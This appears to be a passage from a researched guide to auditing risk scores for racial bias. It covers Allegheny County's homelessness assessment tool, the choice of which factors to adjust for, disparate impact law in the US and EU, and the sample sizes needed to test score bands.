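The county hired the consulting firm Eticas to review AHA before the launch. The firm's report, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), compared the tool's scores with what happened to clients from 2016 and 2017. Among single clients, 23.0% of Black clients and 22.9% of white clients had a high score (9 or 10).

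The reviewers also published false-negative rates, the share of people with each outcome whom the tool had rated low risk. From these rates and the counts in their report, one can calculate how often people with high and low scores had each outcome. In each cell below, the first percentage is for Black clients and the second is for white clients.

| Outcome within 12 months | All single clients | Scores of 9 or 10 | Scores of 1 to 8 |
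|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 20.4%, 22.6% | 51%, 50% | 11%, 14% |
| Frequent emergency room visits | 22.9%, 25.9% | 54%, 56% | 14%, 17% |
| Jail booking | 21.7%, 18.7% | 36%, 34% | 18%, 14% |

Among people with high scores, Black and white clients had each outcome about equally often. This is good evidence that the scores are calibrated in the range that matters most for housing, although it comes from the same records the developers used to build the tool. Among people with lower scores, white clients went to the hospital more often and Black clients went to jail more often. So AHA's lower scores understate white clients' risk when it is measured by hospital use, and Black clients' risk when it is measured by jail.

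The jail label therefore affects how biased the old questionnaire looks. A version of AHA without it would probably rank white clients higher, and the questionnaire's scores for white clients would look less inflated. One argument for dropping the label is that a booking depends on police decisions as well as on a person's circumstances. The county could reply that a night in jail harms a homeless person whatever the reason for the arrest, and that housing is meant partly to prevent such harm.

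The hospital labels may err in the opposite direction, because they count only the care people received. The developers gave the example of a client who has no transport to an emergency room, and Castillo and colleagues pointed to a similar flaw in the medical cost score. If Black clients in Allegheny County also got less hospital care than they needed, AHA understates their risk, and the questionnaire treated them even worse than Cheng and colleagues estimated. The death rates can't show which flaw matters more, because the comparison pools all clients. Deaths by race at each AHA score would be more informative, but only about 1.5% of clients died within a year, so each group would contain few deaths.

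AHA also treats a missing health record as a zero, which can make a person's risk look lower than it is, as Castillo and colleagues warned. Before the switch, the county's data quality indicator averaged 0.87 for white clients and 0.96 for Black clients. This suggests that about 13% of white clients and 4% of Black clients had too short a history for a reliable score. Cheng and colleagues still computed AHA scores for them, so the retrospective scores probably understate the risk of some white clients.

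This error looks too small to overturn the main finding. If every client with a short history should have scored three points higher, the average AHA score would be about 6.7 for white clients and 6.6 for Black clients. Those averages are roughly equal, whereas the questionnaire gave white clients clearly higher scores. The error also cannot explain the gap among people with AHA scores of 9 or 10, most of whom must have had substantial records.

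The questionnaire may also have captured needs that AHA misses. Before the switch, 29.8% of white clients and 25.2% of Black clients were chronically homeless, and white clients reported disabilities slightly more often. The developers' rules for assigning housing define need by combining the AHA score with a history of chronic homelessness. By that definition, some of the white clients' higher questionnaire scores may have been deserved. The regressions with eligibility factors partly address this possibility, and most of the estimated gap remains.

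Castillo and colleagues rated the risk of racial discrimination as low, but their standard was lenient. They treated differences of less than ten percentage points between predicted and observed risk as no great concern, and they called a gap in false-negative rates strong only if one group's rate was double the other's. The racial gap in service rates under the questionnaire was well under ten points, at 3.1, yet it meant that white clients were about a fifth more likely to get a place.

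### What changed after the switch

The developers had expected the new tool to shift many places to Black single adults. They simulated a year in which 415 places for single people became free, and filled them once by questionnaire score and once by AHA score, with the same eligibility rules. Black clients received 127 of the places under the questionnaire and 203 under AHA. More than half of the places went to different people. Those who gained a place had an average AHA score of 9.2, compared with 4.6 for those who lost one, but this gap is mostly a result of using AHA scores to fill the places.

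The simulation had the opposite result for families, with Black families receiving 85 of 192 places under AHA instead of 99. Castillo and colleagues had also found that AHA missed at-risk Black parents more often than at-risk white parents. Cheng and colleagues studied only single adults, so their results do not show whether Black families lost places in practice.

Once AHA was in use, service decisions followed its scores closely. Service rates rose for both groups, and the gap between them went from 3.1 percentage points before the switch to 3.8 afterward.

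The gap was concentrated among clients who took the Alt-AHA survey. Cheng and colleagues found similar service rates for both races when the AHA score determined a client's priority. Among those who took the Alt-AHA, 15.4% of Black clients and 30.0% of white clients got a place. White clients were twice as likely to take the survey, mainly because more of them had short or patchy records in the county.

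Kitagawa's formula, applied to the type of assessment instead of the score, can show how much each of these facts matters. The lower service rate of Black clients within the Alt-AHA group accounts for 2 to 3 points of the 3.8-point gap, depending on whether the published rates cover everyone who took the survey or only those whose survey score counted. A difference of one or two points among the other clients accounts for most of the rest. White clients' greater use of the survey contributes only about 0.3 points, because Alt-AHA clients as a whole were served at nearly the same rate as everyone else. Giving both groups the survey equally often would therefore have done little to close the gap, so it is more important to explain why white clients who took it were served so much more often.

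Survey scores explain part of the gap in service, since white clients averaged 6.1 and Black clients 5.1. But Black clients still had significantly lower odds of service after the researchers adjusted for the score used to prioritize them and the quality of each client's records. When the researchers also adjusted for eligibility factors, the difference was again not statistically significant, but the estimated odds for Black clients were still about half those for white clients. The researchers also compared service rates at each Alt-AHA score and found no significant gap, which they attributed to small numbers. Only 399 clients took the survey, about 135 of them Black, so a few more or fewer enrollments could change the result.

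The survey's accuracy is also uncertain. Among the 399 clients who had both scores, the survey and AHA scores were uncorrelated. Some disagreement is expected, since workers use the survey when AHA lacks data. But the developers designed the two scores to be interchangeable, and the rule of using the higher score is fair only if they are.

The developers had expected to need the survey in fewer than 10% of cases, but 18% of the single adults in the study took it. In its 2026 FAQ, the county still estimates that about 5% of cases lack enough data for an AHA score. The reviewers and the developers' simulation had concentrated on AHA, the main tool, and testing it alone could not have revealed a gap that arose mostly in cases where staff did not use it.

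The switch may well have reduced the racial gap among clients with high AHA scores. Adding up the coefficients in the main regression gives a gap close to zero for this group after the switch, compared with −0.43 before it. But the uncertainty is so large that the change is not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues therefore reported no evidence that the new tool had reduced disparities, though this does not show that it failed to. The clients before and after the switch also differ, because the earlier group includes people with poor records, most of whom would have taken the survey after the switch.

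The pandemic makes any comparison over time harder. Pennsylvania issued a stay-at-home order for the county in March 2020, and the county lifted its own order in September, weeks after AHA's launch. During those months, the county changed its programs to get more people off the streets, and service rates rose for both races. Jail bookings and emergency room visits fell, which affected the data AHA relies on, and the county revised the tool in November 2020 to restore its performance. The regressions adjust for year and season, but they cannot separate the new tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

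The researchers also had ties to the tool. Vaithianathan led its development, Chouldechova commented on the methods, and Drayton had been a part-time intern at the county. They disclosed these ties, and the county could comment on the manuscript but not block it. Their main result is more credible because it is unflattering to AHA. Their claim that the old questionnaire underestimated Black clients calls for more caution, because they used their own tool to judge a rival.

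### What the county has published since

Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the new version of AHA that the county introduced in August 2025. County staff retrained the models on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024 and added a fourth label, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the next 12 months. This label now makes up half of the score, and each of the three older labels makes up a sixth.

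The change matters for the study because the version of AHA that it replaced predicted homelessness barely better than chance, with an AUC of 54%, compared with 52% for the old questionnaire. The earlier AHA had also become less accurate at some of its original tasks. For psychiatric hospital stays, its AUC was 83% in the developers' 2020 tests but 66% in the county's evaluation of the version in use before the update. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a rather weak measure of need as the county now defines it. Scoring the clients from 2018 to 2020 with the new model would show whether their conclusion about the questionnaire still holds.

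Allegheny County DHS's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* presents a model based on another definition of need, the likelihood of a long stay in a shelter. The county estimates that assigning housing by this model would prevent 120% more shelter days than following current federal priorities. A score can be fair by one of these definitions of need and unfair by another because, for example, men and women differ in their risk of homelessness. When the county added homelessness to AHA, the share of women among single adults with the top score fell from 30% to 23%.

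The same update barely changed the racial makeup of the top scores. Black clients are 53% of single adults who score 10, up from 52%. The county takes this as a sign that the update will not shift resources much between racial groups. But the earlier switch had already shown that similar scores do not always lead to similar service rates, and the update report does not give service rates by race.

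It is also unclear whether the new models use race. The county's January 2026 FAQ says they do not. The methodology report from the same month lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic features that the developers considered, and each model kept at least 25 of them.

The county's public claims about fairness go further than this evidence supports. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* calls the tool "far more accurate and equitable" than the questionnaire. Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) says the tool has been shown to improve equity in housing allocation. The update report supports a similar claim with the Eticas review, which examined scores before anyone had used them to assign housing. Cheng and colleagues examined the actual assignments and found no such improvement overall.

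In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), Allegheny County promised to review fairness data at least monthly and said it expected to invite bids in 2021 for an independent evaluation of the tool's impact. The county's list of AHA publications, which runs to January 2026, contains no such evaluation.

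## Deciding which factors to adjust for

The Allegheny County audit first compared clients with the same AHA score, then clients who also had the same age, disability status and veteran status. Each added factor makes the compared clients more alike, but it also changes what the comparison tests. An auditor can make a mistake by adjusting for too few factors or too many.

Suppose an agency serves 60% of disabled people and 20% of everyone else in both group A and group B, and disabled people need the service more. If 50% of group A and 25% of group B are disabled, the agency serves 40% of A and 30% of B overall. An auditor without data on disability would see a 10-point gap and might suspect the staff of favoring A. This error, called omitted-variable bias, comes from leaving out a factor that legitimately affects decisions and differs between the groups. It can also hide a real bias if the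 group that staff treat worse is needier.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) argues that nearly every study has some omitted-variable bias, because a dataset rarely contains everything a decision maker saw. Many analysts respond by adjusting for every factor on record, an approach called kitchen-sink regression. But one of those factors may be the rule or measurement suspected of bias, and adjusting for it produces included-variable bias.

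### The diploma rule at Duke Power

The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In 1955 Duke Power began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, and Black employees were much less likely than white employees to have one. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the rule illegal, although it did not find that the company had meant to discriminate.

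Jung and colleagues quote a 2005 article in which the legal scholar Ian Ayres imagines testing such an employer with a regression that adjusts for diplomas. The adjustment would probably shrink the racial gap, because it would compare Black and white applicants with the same diploma status. But the case was about whether the diploma rule itself unfairly kept Black workers out. If it did, adjusting for diplomas should still shrink the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the rule was fair.

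In a later version of their paper, Jung and colleagues turn the case into a small model. Experience, E, is an employee's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. H is 1 if the employee has a diploma and 0 otherwise, and the chance of promotion is E × H. Half the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and ρ is the correlation between race and having a diploma. Black and white employees with the same experience and diploma status are promoted at the same rate. When employees are matched on experience alone, the average gap in promotion rates is ρ/2.

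If ρ is −0.4, for example, 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the company promotes 35% of the white employees and 15% of the Black employees. Adjusting for the diploma removes this 20-point gap. The adjusted regression describes the company's decisions perfectly, so neither more data nor a better-fitting model would reveal the gap.

In an audit of a risk score, the score is the challenged factor, as the diploma was. Adjusting for the challenged factor can even hide deliberate discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods. An analyst who adjusted for neighborhood would find no discrimination.

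In practice, a diploma probably does predict job performance a little, so leaving it out altogether could cause omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed in 2010 that analysts include such factors but cap their weight at a level they can justify. Jung and colleagues object that a cap for each factor is hard to work out and defend, and they designed a method that takes the weights from data.

### Risk-adjusted regression

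The method uses each factor only as far as it predicts the outcome that matters for the decision. Jung and colleagues tried it on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person has a weapon may also frisk them, patting down their outer clothing. For every stop, officers had to fill in a form with the time, place and suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and reasons such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

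The first step is to estimate each person's risk:

r = P(weapon found if frisked | everything on record, including race)

The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, since only a frisk reveals whether someone had a weapon. They used it to estimate the risk of everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not. They included race because a model can misjudge a group's risk without it. Women, for instance, reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that leaves out sex overstates women's risk.

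The second step is a regression that adjusts for this risk and nothing else:

log-odds(frisk) = θ_group + g(r)

Here g is a curve that lets the chance of a frisk rise or fall with risk. θ_group is zero for white people, so e^θ for another group is the ratio of its odds of being frisked to the odds for white people with the same risk. Furtive movements can now explain a frisk only to the extent that they predict a weapon.

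The third step tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer. Officers may react to things they don't record on the form, such as how a person answers a question. Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden trait that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and let it be common or rare in each racial group. They then calculated the smallest and largest disparities that such a trait could produce. To check that tripling was a severe enough assumption, they deleted 20 recorded factors from artificial data in which they knew the true disparity, and found that the resulting range still contained the true disparity.

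### What the New York stops showed

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table shows Black and Hispanic people's odds of being frisked, relative to white people's, under each kind of adjustment.

| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
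| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The kitchen-sink regression makes most of the gap disappear, while adjusting for risk makes it larger than it was with no adjustment. The gap grows because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. If officers had followed risk, they would have frisked white people more often. The kitchen-sink regression adjusts for every recorded reason as if it were a good one, including furtive movements, which are correlated with race but are a poor guide to who is armed.

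The researchers confirmed this explanation with 10 million simulated stops in which race had no direct effect on frisks. The true risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Their method recovered these odds almost exactly from a sample of 100,000, but the kitchen-sink regression showed nearly equal treatment. The regression was right in one sense, because race had no direct effect. The disparity came entirely from giving weight to the wrong signals, as Duke Power did with its diploma requirement.

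In the real data, the disparities persisted in the test for a hidden trait. The later version of the paper uses a simpler test based on one number, ε, the average error in the risk estimates. It finds the smallest and largest disparities consistent with both this error and the rate at which frisks turned up weapons. Jung and colleagues also divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial makeup of stops and found similar disparities in each. But in the precincts with the highest share of non-white stops, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could reverse the result. Small errors in estimated risk matter a great deal when an outcome is rare, and 0.7 points is almost half the average estimated risk of a Black pedestrian.

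A single average can also hide a pattern that changes with risk. Among low-risk people, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk people they frisked Hispanic people less often. Which of these two groups has the higher average frisk rate therefore depends on how much weight an analyst gives each level of risk. Officers frisked both groups more often than white people at every level.

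No statistical adjustment can make up for stops that officers failed to report. The NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), from the monitor who oversees court-ordered reforms of the department, reports that frisk rates in recorded stops no longer differed significantly by race after the reforms began. But when the analysis allowed for undocumented stops, Black people were about 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people and others between 2016 and 2019.

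### The case for comparing people at equal risk

Decision makers can only estimate what will happen to the people they assess. If two homeless clients each have a 40% chance of a hospital stay next year and only one is later admitted, it would be unreasonable to blame an agency for having treated them alike. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) build on this point in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* to argue that auditors should compare people at equal risk instead of people with the same eventual outcome.

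Suppose everyone has either a 90% or a 10% chance of a hospital stay, and the agency knows which and serves everyone at high risk and no one else. Half of group A and 30% of group B are at high risk. Of every 100 people in A, 50 will go to the hospital, and the agency serves 45 of them, or 90%. In B, 34 will go, and the agency serves 27 of them, or 79%. The agency has perfect risk estimates and applies one rule to everyone, yet there is an 11-point gap in service rates among people who go to the hospital. The gap arises because a larger share of B's hospital patients were at low risk, and nobody could have foreseen their stays. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Closing the gap would mean serving some low-risk members of B ahead of higher-risk members of A.

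This argument is strong when need lies in the future, but weaker when the need already exists and the agency's records are a better guide to it for one group. Suppose half of each group is ill. From its records, the agency estimates a 90% chance of illness for half of group A and 10% for the other half. For group B, the estimates are 60% for half and 40% for the other half. If the agency serves everyone above 50%, it treats people with the same estimated risk alike and serves half of each group. Yet it reaches 90% of the sick people in A and only 60% of those in B. Every estimate is correct given the records, but sick people in B have good reason to complain that the records are a poorer guide to their illness. An auditor should therefore also report the gap in service rates between equally sick people in the two groups, and ask whether the agency could collect better information.

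The case for adjusting for risk depends on the risk estimates being accurate for each group, as they are in both examples. Conditional parity makes the same comparison using the agency's score instead of r, so that score must also be accurate for each group. Building a separate risk model does not help if the model predicts a flawed label, such as medical costs. The frisk data are unusual in having a reliable label, because a search shows whether someone had a weapon.

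### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Economists have made a similar point by asking where discrimination enters a chain of decisions. In the 2024 text of their paper, Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying the same clinic. A nurse writes up each patient's history, and a doctor reads the file and decides whether to recommend a cancer screening.

The first economist gives Black and white patients identical files. The doctor recommends screening to white patients slightly less often, so this economist reports discrimination against them. The second gives patients identical histories to tell the nurse, and finds that white patients get the recommendation slightly more often, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious terms. The third tests everyone for cancer and compares Black and white patients who have the same result. This economist finds that white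 patients are much more likely to get the recommendation, partly because Black patients less often know their family history of the disease, since their families had less contact with doctors.

All three results are correct, but they hold different things fixed. The researchers call the chosen starting point the reference qualification, q. If m(q, A) is the average decision for members of A who start from q, total discrimination is

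T(q) = m(q, A) − m(q, B)

This total is again the sum of a direct part and a systemic part. The systemic part is what would remain if the final decision maker applied one group's rule to both groups. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) traces it to earlier stages of people's lives or to other areas of life.

An audit that compares people with equal risk scores sets q to the score, so like the first economist's study, it measures only the direct part. It can also make a correction look like favoritism. In case 1, the doctor partly offsets the nurse's bias, and the first economist reports this as discrimination against white patients.

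Bohren and colleagues published the final paper in 2025 with two new field experiments that measure how much a comparison at equal information can miss. In the first, they sent car-industry employers invented applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. Among applicants without work experience, those with white names were 13 percentage points (90%) more likely to get a callback. Among applicants with one earlier job, the difference was 4 points. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and the first round of hiring had made experience harder for Black applicants to get.

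To combine these effects, the researchers counted job openings in each area and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. Comparing applicants with the same résumé would have missed that half. The share depends on the estimates of local openings and hiring rates. The researchers had also chosen an industry where earlier work had found especially large racial gaps in callbacks.

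The second experiment concerned recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. The researchers used language models to write letters for identical résumés with male or female names, and the letters differed in tone. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

- male names with the letters for men;
- female names with the same letters for men;
- female names with the letters for women.

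Managers assigned the first set 21% higher wages than the third and rated those applicants as substantially more likely to be hired. The gaps between the first and second sets, which differed only in the name, were small and statistically insignificant. The letters therefore accounted for nearly all of the measured discrimination.

Earlier decisions can change a person's need as well as the information about it. A sick patient whom a clinic turns away may be sicker a year later. Bohren and colleagues call this a technological source of systemic discrimination, in contrast to an informational one such as a biased letter. An auditor who compares people at equal need will catch the informational kind but not the technological kind, because the need being compared already includes the earlier harm. This comparison is reasonable in an audit of one agency's score, but finding no gap at equal need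 does not show that society has treated the groups fairly.

### A working rule for candidate factors

For most factors, an auditor can decide whether to adjust by asking what the factor measures and who determined it. The decision also depends on whether the audit is testing only how staff use the score or the whole process, including the score.

| Kind of factor | Testing how staff use the score | Testing the whole process |
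|---|---|---|
| Legal eligibility | Adjust | Adjust if the agency cannot change the rule; otherwise report results with and without it |
| Real need, measured independently of the score | Optional | Adjust |
| The score | Adjust | Leave out |
| Result of an earlier decision | Adjust if staff have a good reason to use it | Use only to estimate need |

Adjusting for eligibility requires care because eligibility may have nothing to do with need. Jung and colleagues allow factors beyond risk when there is a clear reason for them, so they tested whether location could explain the frisks. They also warn that adjusting for every such factor brings back included-variable bias. Past placements, arrests and disciplinary records belong in the last row of the table. They may help predict need, but adjusting for them directly means treating every earlier decision as fair.

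Veteran status matters mainly for eligibility. Counties can give some federal housing vouchers only to veterans. The cleanest approach is to examine these vouchers separately, comparing Black and white veterans, and then to compare all eligible clients for the remaining housing places. An auditor who instead adds veteran status to a regression on all places assumes that any extra priority for veterans is justified, even where no law requires it. Eligibility can also depend on how someone left the military, which a superior decided. A county auditor can reasonably take that decision as given, but a study of federal housing policy should not.

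Chronic homelessness is harder to classify because it fits three categories. The federal definition requires a disability and about a year of homelessness, either in one stretch or over several episodes. Chronic status determines eligibility for some programs and is a sign of need. But a person can also become chronically homeless because an agency passed them over earlier, and proving the status often depends on records of shelter stays or contact with outreach workers.

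In Allegheny County, white clients were more often recorded as chronically homeless than Black clients. If white clients had been homeless for longer, adjusting for the difference removes omitted-variable bias. If Black clients had been homeless just as long but had less proof, the same adjustment hides part of the disparity. The auditor should first restrict the comparison to programs that require chronic homelessness, then estimate the gap in other programs with and without the adjustment, and check a sample of files for missing proof. Adjusting for eligibility barely changed the estimated gap in Allegheny County, so the result there does not depend on this choice.

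### Disparate impact in US law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a group regardless of intent. The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination by the government but does not generally ban disparate impact. Statutes ban it in particular fields, chiefly employment, housing and credit. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

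Grossman and colleagues describe the usual legal test in three parts. The plaintiff first shows that a policy affects one group disproportionately. The defendant must then show that a legitimate goal justifies the policy. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a workable alternative that serves the goal equally well and does less harm to the group.

These steps call for different statistics. The marginal disparity is evidence for the first step, and a comparison at equal risk is relevant to the second. For the third, an analyst has to simulate other policies. Grossman and colleagues did this with about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of similar estimated risk. Grossman and colleagues also found that police could have recovered more contraband, with fewer searches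 and smaller racial disparities, by searching everyone above a given level of risk. They present this as an illustration of the method and say that a court would need to look more closely at police practices.

When the challenged policy is the score itself, equal service rates at the same score do not settle any of the three questions. Justifying the score requires evidence that it measures need accurately in both groups, and plaintiffs can offer a better score as an alternative.

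Many software audits use only the four-fifths rule, which comes from employment law. It flags a policy if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give an example with rates of 67% and 90%, a ratio of 74%. They caution that the rule is not a legal test for discrimination. The rule also misses the kinds of bias that matter here. The Allegheny questionnaire passes because the Black service rate was 82% of the white rate. Case 3 also passes because the overall rates were equal, even though the score was biased.

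Federal enforcement of disparate impact rules has shrunk rapidly since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such cases low priority. The Federal Trade Commission has given them up. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was withdrawing part of its civil rights rules, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.

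The Education Department followed in July. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department will no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. The rules came under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. Withdrawing them leaves a gap in the oversight of public services, because only the government could enforce them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI.

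In employment, the dispute is over what the law means. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that reads disparate impact law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.

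If courts extended that reading to public services, an agency could defend a risk score without showing that it was equally accurate for both groups. But the opinion does not bind the courts, and only Congress can repeal the disparate impact provisions in the employment statute. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring cases under the laws that allow them, but they will get less federal help. In the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned*, Walk (2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys since January 2025. The federal fair housing office had also shrunk sharply, and EEOC staffing was at its lowest in more than 40 years.

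### Indirect discrimination and the choice of conditions in Europe

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive covers health care, social benefits and housing as well as jobs, so it applies to many of the decisions public agencies make using risk scores.

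Courts have not settled on one statistic for the first part of this test. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for judges. It compares a group's share of the people who miss out with its share of the people who benefit, among people who are alike in some relevant respect, x:

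P(B | not served, x) − P(B | served, x)

A positive result means that B is overrepresented among those who miss out. An analyst can calculate the difference for each value of x and average the results, giving larger categories more weight. The measure describes the disparity but does not show whether it is justified, which is for a court to decide.

One objection is that whoever chooses x can choose the result. In case 1, B makes up 53.1% of the people the agency does not serve and 41.8% of those it does, a disparity of 11.3 points before conditioning on anything. The disparity still averages 11.3 points after conditioning on real need, but it is exactly zero after conditioning on the score band. An agency that wanted to report no disparity could therefore condition on the score and call it a relevant difference between clients.

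Older definitions make it easy to explain away a disparity. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes conditional measures as capturing the discrimination that "cannot be explained by any non-protected characteristics". Taken literally, this would let Duke Power use its diploma requirement as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues want courts and regulators to judge which conditions are legitimate, which helps only if those bodies can see the alternatives. An agency should therefore have to name and justify its conditions before it sees the results, and publish the unadjusted disparity alongside the adjusted one.

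## Sample size and the width of score bands

Audits often report "no significant difference within score bands". This can mean that staff treat the two groups alike, or that each band has too few people to detect a difference in treatment. A band can also be so wide that the people in it have meaningfully different scores.

### What a small band can detect

The Allegheny County data from before the switch cover about 2,150 assessments for each racial group. Spread evenly over ten bands, that gives 215 per group in each band. At a service rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error on the gap in one band is

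1.96 × √[0.15 × 0.85 × (1/215 + 1/215)] ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. A real gap of 3 points, roughly the size of the county's overall gap, would reach statistical significance in a given band only about 14% of the time.

If that gap existed in all ten bands, an auditor would most likely find one or two significant results, and about one time in five would find none. The auditor could easily dismiss a single significant band as chance, because ten bands with no real gap produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. If the auditor used a stricter cutoff to allow for ten tests, the chance of finding no significant results would rise to about three in four. To detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, one band would need about 2,200 people from each group, more than the county had in all ten bands.

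Cheng and colleagues reported no racial gap at equal questionnaire scores. This is good evidence against a large double standard, but they could have missed a gap of a few points. Some clients also appear more than once in the data, so the true margins of error are somewhat wider than this formula gives. The problem is worse for the Alt-AHA survey. If its clients were spread evenly over ten scores, there would be about 13 Black and 26 white clients at each score, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points. The survey's overall gap of 15 points could have been present at every score without being statistically significant.

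Service rates depend partly on chance even when an agency's records cover every client, because chance affects who is eligible and reachable when a place opens up. The past rates themselves have no margin of error, but an auditor who wants to know whether the process treats the groups alike still needs one.

### Pooling the bands

A small gap that runs through all the bands is much easier to detect if the auditor combines them. In a stratified comparison, the auditor calculates the gap d(s) in each band and takes a weighted average:

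D = Σ_s w(s)·d(s) / Σ_s w(s), where w(s) = n_A(s)·n_B(s) / [n_A(s) + n_B(s)]

Here n_A(s) and n_B(s) are the numbers of people from each group in band s. The weights, known as Mantel-Haenszel weights, give more influence to bands where both groups are well represented. A band with 110 people from each group has a weight of 55, while one with 200 from A and 20 from B has a weight of about 18. In the ten-band example, the margin of error on the pooled gap is about 2 points, and the auditor would detect a real 3-point gap almost 80% of the time.

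A logistic regression with group and score as its factors makes much the same comparison. Giving each score its own term is safest, because a regression that assumes service rises steadily with the score can make a sharp cutoff look like a difference between groups.

Opposite gaps still cancel in a pooled estimate, so an auditor should also test whether the gap varies across bands by more than chance would explain. Suppose group A's service rate is 6 percentage points higher in five bands and group B's is 6 points higher in the other five. With 215 people per group in each band, this test would very probably detect the variation, even though a test of any single band would find a significant gap less than half the time.

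### Showing that a gap is negligible

Even if a pooled test finds no gap, one may still exist. To show that any gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. In advance, the auditor sets a margin, the largest gap that would count as negligible. The agency passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

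*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) builds an audit around this test. A company passes if the interval lies inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so a small sample no longer works in its favor.

The test needs a lot of data. In the ten-band example, the 90% interval for the pooled gap extends 1.8 points either way. With a 3-point margin, an agency with no real gap would pass about 73% of the time. With a 2-point margin, it would pass only 15% of the time, and it would need about 5,500 people per group to pass 80% of the time. Within a single band, the interval extends 5.7 points either way, so no agency could pass with a 3-point margin.

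The choice of margin can determine whether an insurer passes. Huang and Hooker applied their test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, comparing zip codes with mostly minority residents to white zip codes of similar risk. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in the minority zip codes, and all 34 insurers failed. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more. It exceeded a limit of 5% of the average premium, but would have passed under the four-fifths rule alone.

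The 2018 paper *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* argues that the margin must be independent of the data, and that an auditor without such a margin can report the confidence interval instead. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an auditor would treat the loss of about 44 places as negligible across the county's 2,176 assessments of Black clients.

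### Bands that are too wide or too narrow

Wider bands hold more people, but they combine people with different scores. Suppose a band covers scores of 7 and 8, and staff serve 20% of people who score 7 and 40% of people who score 8, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Served at a score of 7 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 150 |
| Served at a score of 8 | 60 of 150 | 20 of 50 |
| Served in the whole band | 70 of 200 (35%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

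Staff follow the score exactly, but the band shows a 10-point gap because B's members cluster at the low end of the band. This gap is the score part of Kitagawa's formula, applied within a single band.

A wide band can also hide a double standard. Suppose the two groups swap scores, so that B's members cluster at 8, and staff serve B's members 10 percentage points less often than A's at each score. Both groups then have a service rate of 25% for the band.

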